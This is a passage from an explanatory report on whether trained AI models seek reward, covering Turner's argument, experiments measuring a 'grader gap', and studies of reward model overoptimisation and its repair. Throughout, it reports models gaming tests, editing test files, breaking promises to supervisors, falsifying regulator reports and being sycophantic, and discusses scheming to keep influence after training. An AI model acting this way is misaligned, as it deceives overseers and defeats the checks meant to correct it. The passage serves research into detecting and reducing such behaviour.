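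Turner imagines a person who presses a reward button whenever an AI puts trash in a can. The AI's network is processing trash and cans at the time, so training strengthens rules such as "if there is trash ahead, grab it". Later the AI learns that the button exists and that it could press it itself. Turner sees no reason why it would, because training has never strengthened any thought about the button. Pressing it would also train the AI to press buttons, after which it would put away less trash, so an AI that cares about trash has a reason to leave its reward channel alone.

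He calls a system a "reward optimizer" if it would reliably choose getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting reward. He expects intelligent systems to have some weak interest in reward but not to make it their main goal, unless the AI happens to press the button early in training, because the reward would then strengthen button-pressing. He advises keeping the button out of reach until the AI can foresee what pressing it would do.

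### The selection argument

Turner disputes the usual reply that, because training selects for systems that get high reward, it should select for systems that try to get it. Turner's counterexample is evolution, which selected for passing on genes but did not produce people who care mainly about that. Training that selects for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as it favours agents that seek reward.

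In a comment on Turner's essay, Paul Christiano gave a more precise version of the selection argument. He argued that, in practice, reward will not always match task completion unless developers take extraordinary care over the reward signal. A system that understands its situation will then tend to score higher by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, and training should favour the higher-scoring policy. Lukas Finnveden added that a system trained on human feedback could almost always do slightly better by working out what the human would rate highest. Steven Byrnes replied that small differences in reward may not determine which policy training produces, because other features of the training algorithm can favour one that scores slightly worse.

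Whether a system pursues reward also depends on the algorithm. An agent that predicts future reward and plans to increase it pursues reward by design, and Turner's argument was not about such agents. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris try to put both positions in one framework. A motive gains influence over a system to the extent that acting on it produces behaviour that training reinforces. They consider a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. An agent with the intended motive, which is to pass only the correct tests, loses reward whenever a test is faulty, while agents with several other motives could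 score perfectly. One might want reward itself. Another might want something else in the long run and score well to gain influence after training, which researchers call scheming. A third might have a set of narrow drives that together cover every kind of task in its training.

An agent with a patchwork of habits has no habit for a new kind of training task, but it may still be able to work out what the grader will reward. If it acts on that and succeeds, training strengthens the more general motive. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to the way language models learn general patterns instead of memorising texts. However, developers may use only a few reward functions, and a patchwork would then be enough. Many current models also probably finish training without ever trying some of the cheats that would have been rewarded, so they stay closer to what they learned from imitating text. Mallen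 and Shlegeris therefore treat selection as crucial but not overriding. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that the framework leaves out an important influence, the conclusions a system reaches when it reflects on its own motives.

Turner's trash-collecting AI had its habits before it learned about the button. A language model, by contrast, is trained on text about reinforcement learning, graders and reward before it receives any reward. It can therefore think about what the grader will reward from the start of reinforcement learning, and training can strengthen such thoughts whenever they help. Turner wrote that he had not yet analysed the effect of starting from a language model. He also accepted that training on a broad range of tasks might reinforce reward-focused thinking, since it would be of some use in all of them, whereas a habit that helps with solving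 mazes wouldn't help with writing sonnets.

Each view has different implications for tampering. If Turner is right, a system that learned to do honest work and was never rewarded for tampering should leave its reward channel alone later, even when nobody is watching. A system that pursues reward should tamper whenever it expects tampering to increase its reward, and its behaviour should change when its beliefs about the grader change. A patchwork could do either depending on the setting, so it might edit test files in coding tasks but behave honestly in conversation.

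### How to measure reward-seeking

In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for scheming, published a test of the prediction about beliefs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The paper also counts a monitor that watches the model after release as a grader.

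Reward-seeking is a motive, while reward hacking is a behavior. A model can hack without seeking reward, for example if it has picked up a habit of marking difficult tests as "skip" without any idea that a grader exists. A model that does seek reward may never hack if its graders are careful and well informed.

A model's reasoning and answers sometimes reveal that it is seeking reward. The researchers asked one model for a random odd number and added a stray block of metadata describing a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered "4". But a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test. When GPT-5.5 was shown a conflict between a grader and a user, it treated the conflict as a test and wrote code in the style the user preferred. A model's reasoning can also be hard to interpret. OpenAI reported that after long reinforcement learning, some of it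 was so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in training.

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed instead of telling them anything in the prompt. They fine-tuned each model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers that treated a false claim as fact. The claims concerned trivial matters of Python style, such as whether to build a list with a one-line "comprehension" or an explicit loop. The documents described what somebody preferred but never how AI models behaved, so they gave the model no AI behavior to imitate.

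In early trials, the documents described one authority's preference at a time, and the results were uninformative because a model could infer one authority's preference from another's. One model, which the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, was given documents in which European law required comprehensions. It inferred that the leadership would endorse the law, and wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model whose goal is to help users might copy the grader's taste on the assumption that users share it.

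The final method gives the grader and a second authority opposite preferences. The researchers fine-tune one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy on documents that say the reverse. A summary by the same team, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the "grader gap" as

rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate of comprehensions in the second copy.

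The following rates are invented to show how the measure works:

| Imaginary model | First copy: grader prefers comprehensions, users loops | Second copy: grader prefers loops, users comprehensions | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sides with the grader | 70% | 40% | +30 points |
| Sides with users | 40% | 70% | −30 points |
| Writes comprehensions because the documents keep mentioning them | 75% | 75% | 0 |

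For most comparisons the team used log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), instead of the raw rates p, because a rate already near 100% can't rise much further, however strongly the model favours the grader. A rise from 97% to 99% is much smaller in raw terms than one from 50% to 75%, but both roughly triple the odds, so the two changes are about equal in log-odds. For the first model in the table, the gap in log-odds is 0.85 − (−0.41), or about 1.25.

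### The grader gap over a training run

The team applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a reinforcement learning run in OpenAI's o3 family. The run was meant to improve capability and included no safety training. They set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law against one another in six pairs, with three style choices and both directions for each pair. This produced 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, which they tested on 14 sets of coding tasks.

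On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest against all three opposing authorities. The team put the probability of a real increase at almost exactly 1 for each pairing. Pairings without the grader changed comparatively little. If the model had merely become more obedient to whatever its documents said, those pairings should have shifted as well.

The results behind the average varied by task. The rise was clear on short Python problems, but inconclusive on a set of exercises that the model solved as an agent with tools. On a set that combined coding with ethical dilemmas, the gap between grader and users more likely shrank than grew. The agentic exercises are closest to the work in which coding agents can edit their tests, so the inconclusive result there limits what we can infer about tampering from the average.

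A model gives up nothing by changing its style, so the team also tested honesty. In one task, the model needs a restricted editing tool to finish a program, but it can get access only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. After reading them, the late checkpoint broke its promise in 87% of runs, compared with 9% when the preferences were swapped. The early checkpoint's rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points between the two checkpoints. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which a model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

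In one transcript, which the researchers say they picked for effect, the late checkpoint noted that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then considered whether the grader would pass an honest admission that the task was impossible. It concluded that the unit tests would fail, so it made the promise, which it then broke.

The 87% was close to the checkpoint's rate before it had read any documents. The documents that said the grader rewards honesty had a larger effect. They made a mostly dishonest model mostly honest, even though they also said its developer wanted the task finished. This is encouraging for feedback in one respect, because the model behaved well when it believed good behaviour would be rewarded, but it also means the good behaviour depended on that belief.

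The result is evidence against the view that reward would be only a minor motive, at least for this checkpoint and these tasks. A model that keeps its promise here fails the task, so the choice resembles the one in Turner's definition of a reward optimiser. The experiment shows that beliefs about the grader can outweigh a developer's stated wishes. But the model had no chance to tamper with its grader in either test, so we don't know whether it would have.

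### Checks on the measurement

The documents about graders might have been more persuasive than the others. To test for this, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. The grader-pleasing version, for instance, favoured the grader over users by 81 points. On three other sets of tasks, however, the user-pleasing version still leaned slightly towards the grader. The team attributes this to weak training of that version and to the original model's existing lean. That is plausible, since the training did move it towards users, but the result is a reason to trust changes in the gap between grader and users more than the size of the gap.

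The team also tested two models trained by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood had rewarded the models for passing unit tests, and both had learned to tamper with the reward by editing the test files. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points for the unmodified gpt-oss-120b to 86 for the tampering version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 points to 15. Redwood separately had the impression that Kimi learned to seek reward less strongly than gpt-oss-120b.

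The documents never mentioned test files. Learning only a trick for editing those files would not explain why a model changed its list-building style to suit a grader, so the result suggests that rewarded tampering strengthened a more general motive, as we would expect from the selection argument. Because there were only two models and the effects differed so much, the result provides little evidence about how large the change would usually be.

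The researchers considered other explanations for the trend in o3. Later checkpoints mentioned the implanted facts more often in their reasoning, which could have widened the gap by itself. The gap still widened when the researchers counted only answers that recalled the facts correctly, but this filter discarded about 99% or more of the early checkpoint's answers on ten of the 14 task sets. Longer reasoning did not explain the trend either. They have not ruled out that coding makes any strong programmer think of graders. They propose testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, which is also closely associated with code.

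### Limits and criticism

All the evidence for a rise during training comes from one run of one model family, which is older than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the tasks were short. The measurements also directly apply only to the fine-tuned copies, and the documents may have changed more in those copies than the intended beliefs. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026) describes a separate attempt to teach Kimi K2.5 that a high benchmark score would lead developers to erase some of its abilities. The model sometimes concluded that its abilities had already been erased and did badly because it thought it wasn't clever enough.

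The lack of safety training is probably the study's most important limitation for anyone interested in released models. A reader of *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, a version of the study posted for discussion, suggested that safety training might have led the models to favor the leadership's preferences over the grader's. The reader also thought it odd for company leaders to hold strong views about quotation marks. That oddity could inflate the grader's lead on style, but it matters less in the honesty tests, where the leadership's wishes were ordinary.

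The unmodified gpt-oss-120b had been through safety training and still favoured the grader, which is some evidence against the reader's suggestion. But fine-tuning can undo safety training, as the researchers point out, so fine-tuning on the documents might have weakened whatever restrained the model. Apollo Research has released the documents, so others can repeat the measurement on newer models.

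Anthropic studied a related question by intervening on a model's internal activity instead of its beliefs. Højmark and colleagues report that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of a grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. In passages that the reader quoted under the discussion version, Anthropic described the effects as mainly superficial changes in style and presentation, and found no egregious increase in misaligned behaviour. So a model may track its grader closely without relying on that tracking to behave well.

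The study's definition also covers two different motives. A model may value the grader's approval for its own sake, or it may use approval to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding changes to its parameters. Either motive makes its behaviour depend on what the grader rewards. The researchers think that current reward-seeking is mostly of the first kind, but say that their results fit either. To tell the two apart, they propose varying a different belief, namely whether the grader has any power over the model's long-term goals. Only a model that uses approval as a means should change its behaviour in response.

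Mallen and Shlegeris describe another way to separate some of these motives. Developers could credibly offer a model high reward for a harmful act. A model that values reward itself would accept, even knowing that the developers would then try to train the tendency away, whereas one that wanted to keep its influence after training would try to hide its motive. The second kind is more worrying for tampering because it could behave well for as long as its graders had power over it. In October 2026, Apollo Research published *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, a paper about a model from another developer. A model would need to consider this to use approval strategically, but it could also do so for harmless reasons.

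### What further training can change

Separating an aligned policy from a reward-seeking one through training is as hard as separating the direct translator from the human simulator in the vault example. The aligned and reward-seeking policies behave the same way and earn the same reward whenever the grader's verdict matches the developer's intentions. When the grader is wrong, the aligned policy loses reward by doing what the developer intended, while a reward-seeker that predicts the mistake earns that reward.

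More accurate feedback makes such mistakes rarer and so weakens the pressure towards reward-seeking. This helps most when a model starts out with good motives. But even with a perfect grader, a reward-seeking model can score as well as an aligned one, because training cannot reward a model for not trying to get reward. Which policy emerges then depends on what the model learned before and which policy is easier to learn. This could favour the aligned policy, since Mallen and Shlegeris point out that the intended motives may be especially salient to a model and that simple habits are faster than reasoning about a grader.

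It is also unclear what a model learns from penalties for tampering. A model that loses reward for editing a test file may learn that such edits are wrong, or only that graders check for them in this sort of task. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary support for this concern from an earlier experiment by the same two organisations. In that experiment, training against covert misbehaviour carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

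They suggest measuring the grader gap repeatedly while a model trains. A sudden rise might show that the grader has started rewarding something the model recognises as unintended, perhaps before the model cheats often enough for anyone to notice. They have not yet tested whether the warning would come in time.

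## How the amount of feedback affects exploitation of reward models

Developers can try to correct a reward model's mistakes by collecting more human judgements, and several groups have measured how well this works. In their experiments, the policy could exploit errors in the reward model but could not interfere with the rest of the reward channel, so the results are mainly about reward gaming. They apply to tampering only where more human judgements would help for the same reasons.

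### What comparisons determine

The Bradley–Terry model turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater chooses one answer over the other. To fit a reward model, developers minimise the loss

L = −Σ log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where the sum runs over all comparisons, y₁ is the answer the rater chose and y₂ is the one the rater rejected. If the model scores the chosen answer two points higher, it gave that choice a probability of 0.88, and the comparison adds 0.13 to the loss. If it scores the chosen answer two points lower, the comparison adds 2.13. Each training step pushes the two scores apart in proportion to 1 − σ(gap), which is 0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the second, so the model changes most where it predicted badly.

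The gap between the reward scores of two responses reflects how much raters disagree about which is better. If 73 out of 100 raters choose A over B, the best-fitting gap is about 1, and if 88 do, it is about 2. Developers rarely collect a hundred judgements on one pair, so the reward model has to combine judgements from pairs that look similar.

A reward model is trained only on the answers that raters compared. It scores every other answer by generalising from those, which can go wrong systematically. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the example of answer length in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher even where extra length no longer helps. Gao et al. had seen trained policies write very long answers when people would have preferred a short one.

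### A one-in-a-million flaw

Suppose one in a million of the initial policy's outputs exploits a flaw in the reward model. The reward model overrates those outputs by 10 points and scores everything else correctly. Its average error is then 0.00001 points, so it looks very accurate.

If one output in a million contains an exploit, the chance that n random samples include none is (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ. This is about 90% for 100,000 samples and about 5% for three million. So a developer who relies on random sampling needs to label millions of outputs to be fairly sure of including even one exploit.

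Training then changes how often the exploit occurs. The usual measure of how far a policy has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

which is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times likelier the new policy makes each one. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The penalty in RLHF is this quantity multiplied by β. Raising the exploit's frequency from one in a million to one half, while keeping the other outputs in their original proportions, costs ½·ln(0.5/10⁻⁶) + ½·ln(0.5), or about 6.2 nats. Generating 1,000 answers and keeping the one with the highest score costs almost as much, about 5.9 nats, and reinforcement learning runs can exceed 200. At the new frequency, the reward model's average error is 5 points instead of 0.00001, although the reward model itself has not changed.

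The penalty may do little to prevent this. The policy that maximises penalised reward produces each output with probability proportional to π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β). If all other outputs score the same, the exploit makes up half of this policy's outputs once its score exceeds theirs by β·ln(10⁶), or about 13.8β. With β = 0.0001, a value used in one of the experiments below, a difference of 0.0014 points is enough.

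However, this describes the best possible policy, and training may not find it. The policy has to produce the exploit before training can reinforce it, and at the start it produces the exploit as rarely as raters see it. A million samples would have a 63% chance of including it at least once. Flaws that a policy can exploit gradually are easier to find. For example, if a reward model favors long answers, a slightly longer answer already scores slightly higher.

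For feedback to help, raters must also recognise the exploits they see. If they recognise one exploit in ten, there is still a 74% chance that nobody marks one down in three million samples. When raters mistake an exploit for good work, their labels train the reward model to overrate it.

A deliberate search could find the flaw in far fewer attempts. If a skilled tester triggered it once in a hundred attempts, 300 attempts would give the same 95% chance of finding it as three million random samples.

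### What accuracy can and cannot guarantee

If a reward model's average error on the initial policy's outputs is ε, its error on an output which that policy produces with probability δ could be as large as ε/δ. To guarantee an error below 0.1 on an output with a one-in-a-million probability, a developer would need an average error below 10⁻⁷.

A low average error does not guarantee low regret. Suppose that true rewards run from 0 to 1 and that some worthless output is slightly rarer than ε. A reward model can score everything else correctly, give the worthless output slightly more than 1 and still have an average error below ε. A policy that maximises this model's score will produce only the worthless output, which gives the largest possible regret. More labels can reduce ε, which leaves fewer outputs rare enough to cause this, but some output could still be rare enough as long as ε is above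 zero.

A guarantee is possible if the labels cover the outputs the trained policy produces. If the new policy makes no output more than C times likelier than before, the reward model's average error on the new policy's outputs is at most C × ε. In the example above, C is 500,000. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarises a related result that Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved in 2023 for reward models that are linear in known features. A policy trained on the best-fitting reward model can fail, while one trained on a pessimistic version, which lowers an answer's score when the data leave that score uncertain, succeeds if the data meet a coverage condition.

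Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask for a much stronger guarantee. They call a proxy reward unhackable if no policy change that raises the expected proxy reward lowers the expected true reward. They assume finitely many states and actions, with every state reachable. If the system may choose its actions at random with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only in two uninteresting cases, when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or when one of the two rewards treats all policies as equally good.

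Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is truly worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot must clean each room either always or never, but hackable if it can clean rooms with any probability. Suppose the robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, 60% of the time, the proxy reward rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while the true reward falls from 1.5 to 0.6.

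More feedback is unlikely to make a reward model unhackable, because a model fitted to a finite set of imperfect labels will hardly ever rank every policy correctly. But the definition is strict. A proxy fails if it conflicts with the true reward even slightly on any pair of policies, including policies that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens the practical conclusion. They also show that if the system can choose only from a finite set of policies, unhackable proxies other than the two uninteresting kinds always exist.

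Feedback can meet a weaker standard, which allows some exploitation as long as the trained policy does at least as well as a reference policy. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour is hackable only if maximising it produces a policy that earns less true reward than the reference. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its method for correcting a flawed reward function prevents this.

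### When a KL penalty limits the damage

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out in *Catastrophic Goodhart* when developers can rely on the KL penalty to limit exploitation. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is an output's true value and X is the reward model's error. The answer depends on how quickly extreme rewards become rare under the initial policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential decay, and light-tailed otherwise.

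If the reward U is heavy-tailed with a finite average under the initial policy, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the initial one. For example, if the initial policy produces rewards above t with probability 1/t², a new policy could produce rewards above a million once in 100,000 outputs. This would add at least 10 to the average reward but only about 0.00015 nats of KL divergence. If rewards above t occurred with probability e^(−t) instead, the same change would add about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues call the heavy-tailed case "catastrophic Goodhart" because, if true value is light-tailed, such a policy may be no better than the initial one despite its enormous reward.

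They also prove that if the true value V and the reward model's error X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the true value of the best penalised policy grows without limit as developers relax the penalty. But they say independence seems to fail in practice. For example, an answer's length affects both its quality and the reward model's error.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for strings of text that one of the models would score highly. Using the best string 1% of the time would raise a policy's average reward by only about 0.02 points, while adding more than 13 nats of KL divergence from the initial policy. The divergence is this large because the string was extremely unlikely under the initial policy, with a log-probability of about −1,340, compared with −13.8 for a one-in-a-million exploit.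 A KL penalty therefore does much more to keep a policy away from gibberish than to stop it from flattering people or writing too much.

The theorem about heavy tails shows that bad policies with high reward exist, but not that training finds them. Limiting the range of scores also rules out this failure, although a policy can still exploit errors within the range.

### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

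Measuring overoptimisation directly would take many human judgements, because people would have to judge true quality at every stage of training. In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided this by using a large reward model in place of people. They took the six-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as this "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with three million to three billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

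The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d = √KL as the distance from the initial policy, the gold score R followed

R = d(α − β·d) for best-of-n sampling, and R = d(α − β·log d) for reinforcement learning.

Best-of-n sampling means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. In these formulas, α sets how steeply true quality rises at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain (this β is not the weight of the KL penalty). For best-of-n, true quality peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β), and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. A better proxy with the same α and half the β can therefore be optimized twice as far before quality peaks, for twice the gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up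 to 60,000.

More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Four passes over the same data gave the same gold score as one, but a single pass over four times as much data gave a substantially higher score, so the gain came from new information rather than extra training. Larger proxy reward models also gave better results, and the trend was smoother than the one for data. Larger policies started out better and gained less, but didn't overoptimise more, although only two policy sizes were tested.

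A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved past the peak gold score, but it didn't raise the gold score at any given distance from the initial policy. The team warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall in true quality in these experiments mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. Random noise in the proxy score can slow improvement without causing a fall. Suppose that the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and that both follow bell curves. Choosing outputs with high proxy scores then selects for both quality and noise, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, half of any apparent gain is real. Under these assumptions, true quality rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls.

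### How much more data buys

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of more data. Four years later, Aouad and colleagues proposed one. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, and a policy can gain at most

s·√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because the best of m random draws from a bell curve is only about s·√(2 ln m) above the average, and M comparisons can provide information about at most 2M answers. The formula also indicates how far to optimise. If p is 0.01, then 300,000 comparisons can support about 8.7 nats of useful optimisation, and going further risks overoptimisation.

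One test of the formula used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. As the number of comparisons, M, grew from 600 to 300,000, the best achievable gold score rose in line with √(ln M). For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. A curve based on ln M fitted almost as well for that proxy, so it is more certain that returns diminish sharply than that the exact formula is right. The formula also fitted well when about a third of the labels were randomly reversed.

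Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 raises √(ln M) from 2.53 to 3.55. Raising √(ln M) by the same amount again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons, or 4,000 times as many.

Each prompt in the experiment contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The gains from larger datasets may therefore come as much from more varied prompts as from more comparisons. The researchers also used the gold score to find the best stopping point for each proxy. Developers who can't see true quality may stop too late and get smaller gains.

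The theory also assumes that nobody uses the results of earlier comparisons to choose later ones. It therefore leaves open whether well-chosen comparisons would improve on the slow returns it predicts from more feedback.

### Repeated rounds of feedback

One way to choose better is to collect labels on the policy's current outputs. Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting a run into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by β·d·log k. Each extra round would add less, with a gain of 0.69βd from going from one round to two and 0.29βd from going from three to four. They assumed that each new reward model would be as good as the last and that the distances covered in each round would add up.

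Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They used a policy with 410 million parameters, proxies with 70 or 160 million and a gold model with seven billion. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, and the gold model picked the better answer to each. They repeated most configurations eight times with different random seeds.

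After one round of feedback, the gold score collapsed beyond a divergence of about 200 nats and fell below zero. After four rounds, with the policy restarted from its initial version each time, the score stayed positive even at high divergence. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best. Gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained with every method tried.

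The pooled approach had 4,000 comparisons by the end, so its advantage could come from having more data. But the team also tried training each reward model only on the latest 1,000 comparisons. This did less well than pooling, but it greatly improved on the first round and prevented the collapse. The first round used the same number of labels, so the improvement came from labelling outputs closer to those the policy had learned to produce. However, the starting point was weak, since 1,000 comparisons is below the threshold at which Gao and colleagues' reward models began to work.

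Results also depend on whether each round starts with a fresh policy. When each round continued from the previous policy, the policy didn't recover from early overoptimisation, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to the policy's outputs becoming less varied, which leaves later training with less variety to learn from. Correcting the reward model therefore doesn't always correct a policy that has already learned to exploit it. Starting each round partway between the old and new policies produced steady improvement on average, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

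Wang and colleagues suggest that repeated training could have a worse outcome, in which policies and evaluators adapt to each other and settle on shared blind spots. The experiment by Wolf and colleagues could not fully test this because their gold model both supplied the labels and defined true quality, so it never misjudged quality. Human raters, however, can overlook the same flaw in every round, and pooling their labels would then preserve it.

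### Searching for exploits and repairing the reward model

Developers can also search for exploits deliberately. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one model, the Hacker, to find outputs that a fixed reward model overrates. A second network, the Auditor, learned to recognise these outputs from the reward model's internal activity, and the Hacker also earned reward for evading it. The team then tried two defences. One retrained the reward model on the exploits the Hacker had found. The other kept the old reward model and had the Auditor cut the reward for suspicious outputs during training.

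The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming in code includes hard-coding expected outputs and manipulating test assertions.

| Training method | Sycophancy | Average length of summaries (tokens) | Gaming in code | Success on held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
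| Plain reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| With a KL penalty | 53.8% | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Reward model retrained on found exploits | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Retraining on discovered exploits undid about three-quarters of the rise in sycophancy but less than half of the rise in code gaming. The Auditor undid about 93% of the rise in sycophancy and 73% of the rise in code gaming, and the model also solved more problems. But it still gamed its coding tasks almost five times as often as it had before reinforcement learning.

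The Auditor did better because it used information in the reward model that the model's scores did not reflect. On a balanced set of high-scoring outputs, the reward model gave exploits an average score of 0.89 and genuine answers 0.91, while the Auditor gave exploits 0.21 and genuine answers 0.89. This suggests that developers can sometimes reduce exploitation by making better use of what a reward model has already learned, without collecting many more human labels.

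But training an Auditor on one exploit did little to help it detect a very different one. An Auditor trained on sycophancy was good at detecting padded answers, but Auditors trained on either of those could barely detect code gaming, scoring 0.58 and 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Exploitation spread more easily. A Hacker rewarded only for gaming code was sycophantic 58.7% of the time, up from 36.2%.

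Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, edited reward models directly. They first tested eight open reward models on 1,203 pairs, each containing a good answer and a similar one with a deliberate flaw, such as a made-up authority or a missing caveat. The models scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs, but some did far worse on particular flaws. One model with three billion parameters chose correctly only 21% of the time when the flawed answer lacked caveats. Larger models were not reliably better, since the largest, with 20 billion parameters, did worse overall than models with three and eight billion.

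The edit changes the last step of these reward models, which computes the score as w·h, where h is a list of numbers representing the answer and w is a fixed list of weights. For each targeted flaw, the team took pairs in which the flawed answer had scored higher and averaged the difference in h between the two answers. This gives the direction in which the flaw wrongly raises the score. They then removed the part of w that points in those directions, so that moving h along them raised the score less.

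On the targeted flaws, this raised the share of correct choices by more than 20 percentage points on average, compared with about seven for ordinary fine-tuning that included the same examples. The examples came from a training set of only about 160 pairs. On other flaws, accuracy rose for five of the eight models and fell by up to two points for the other three. Liu and colleagues did not train a policy against the edited models, so it is unclear whether a policy would find other weaknesses.

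Developers can also estimate the reward that a trained policy appears to follow. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a network to distinguish a model's answers before RLHF from its answers afterwards. Under the penalised objective, training makes an output likelier the more reward it earns, so the network also provides an estimate of the reward. This estimate correlated with the true training reward at 0.89 or higher. The team split it into interpretable features, used known examples of exploitation to identify suspicious features and retrained the policy without those features. This reduced exploitation and kept the model's abilities within 3% of the original.

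All these repairs require a person or an automated search to find an exploit first. A few hundred well-chosen examples can then fix that exploit and similar ones, which a huge random sample might not.

### How far this applies to tampering

The experiments give strong evidence that better feedback reduces reward gaming but has not eliminated it. They provide less evidence about tampering because the policies could only produce text for a reward model to score. Gao and colleagues excluded policies that actively manipulate the proxy because theirs were not capable enough to do this, and warned that their curves might not hold for more capable ones.

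The reward that reaches the training algorithm can be written as V + X + T, where V is true value, X is the reward model's error and T is whatever the system adds by tampering. More labels can reduce X but do not change T. The curves that relate the number of comparisons to true quality describe X, so they are not a sound basis for predicting how much feedback would prevent tampering.

The negative results carry over better to tampering. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking, with the corrupted reward as the proxy, so their theorem applies to it too. Heavy tails could also be a worse problem, because a system that can write any number into its stored score could make T arbitrarily large. Limiting the score to a fixed range would prevent extreme values, but the system could still give itself the maximum every time.

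More feedback could still help against visible tampering. For example, a coding agent's edits to a test file may appear in the record that the reward model reads, and labels on those edits could then work much as they do against gaming. The results for code gaming offer some support, but they count hard-coded answers and manipulated assertions together, so they don't show how much the defences reduced each. The Auditor's poor performance on unfamiliar exploits suggests that labels on flattery or padding would not be enough to prevent tampering.

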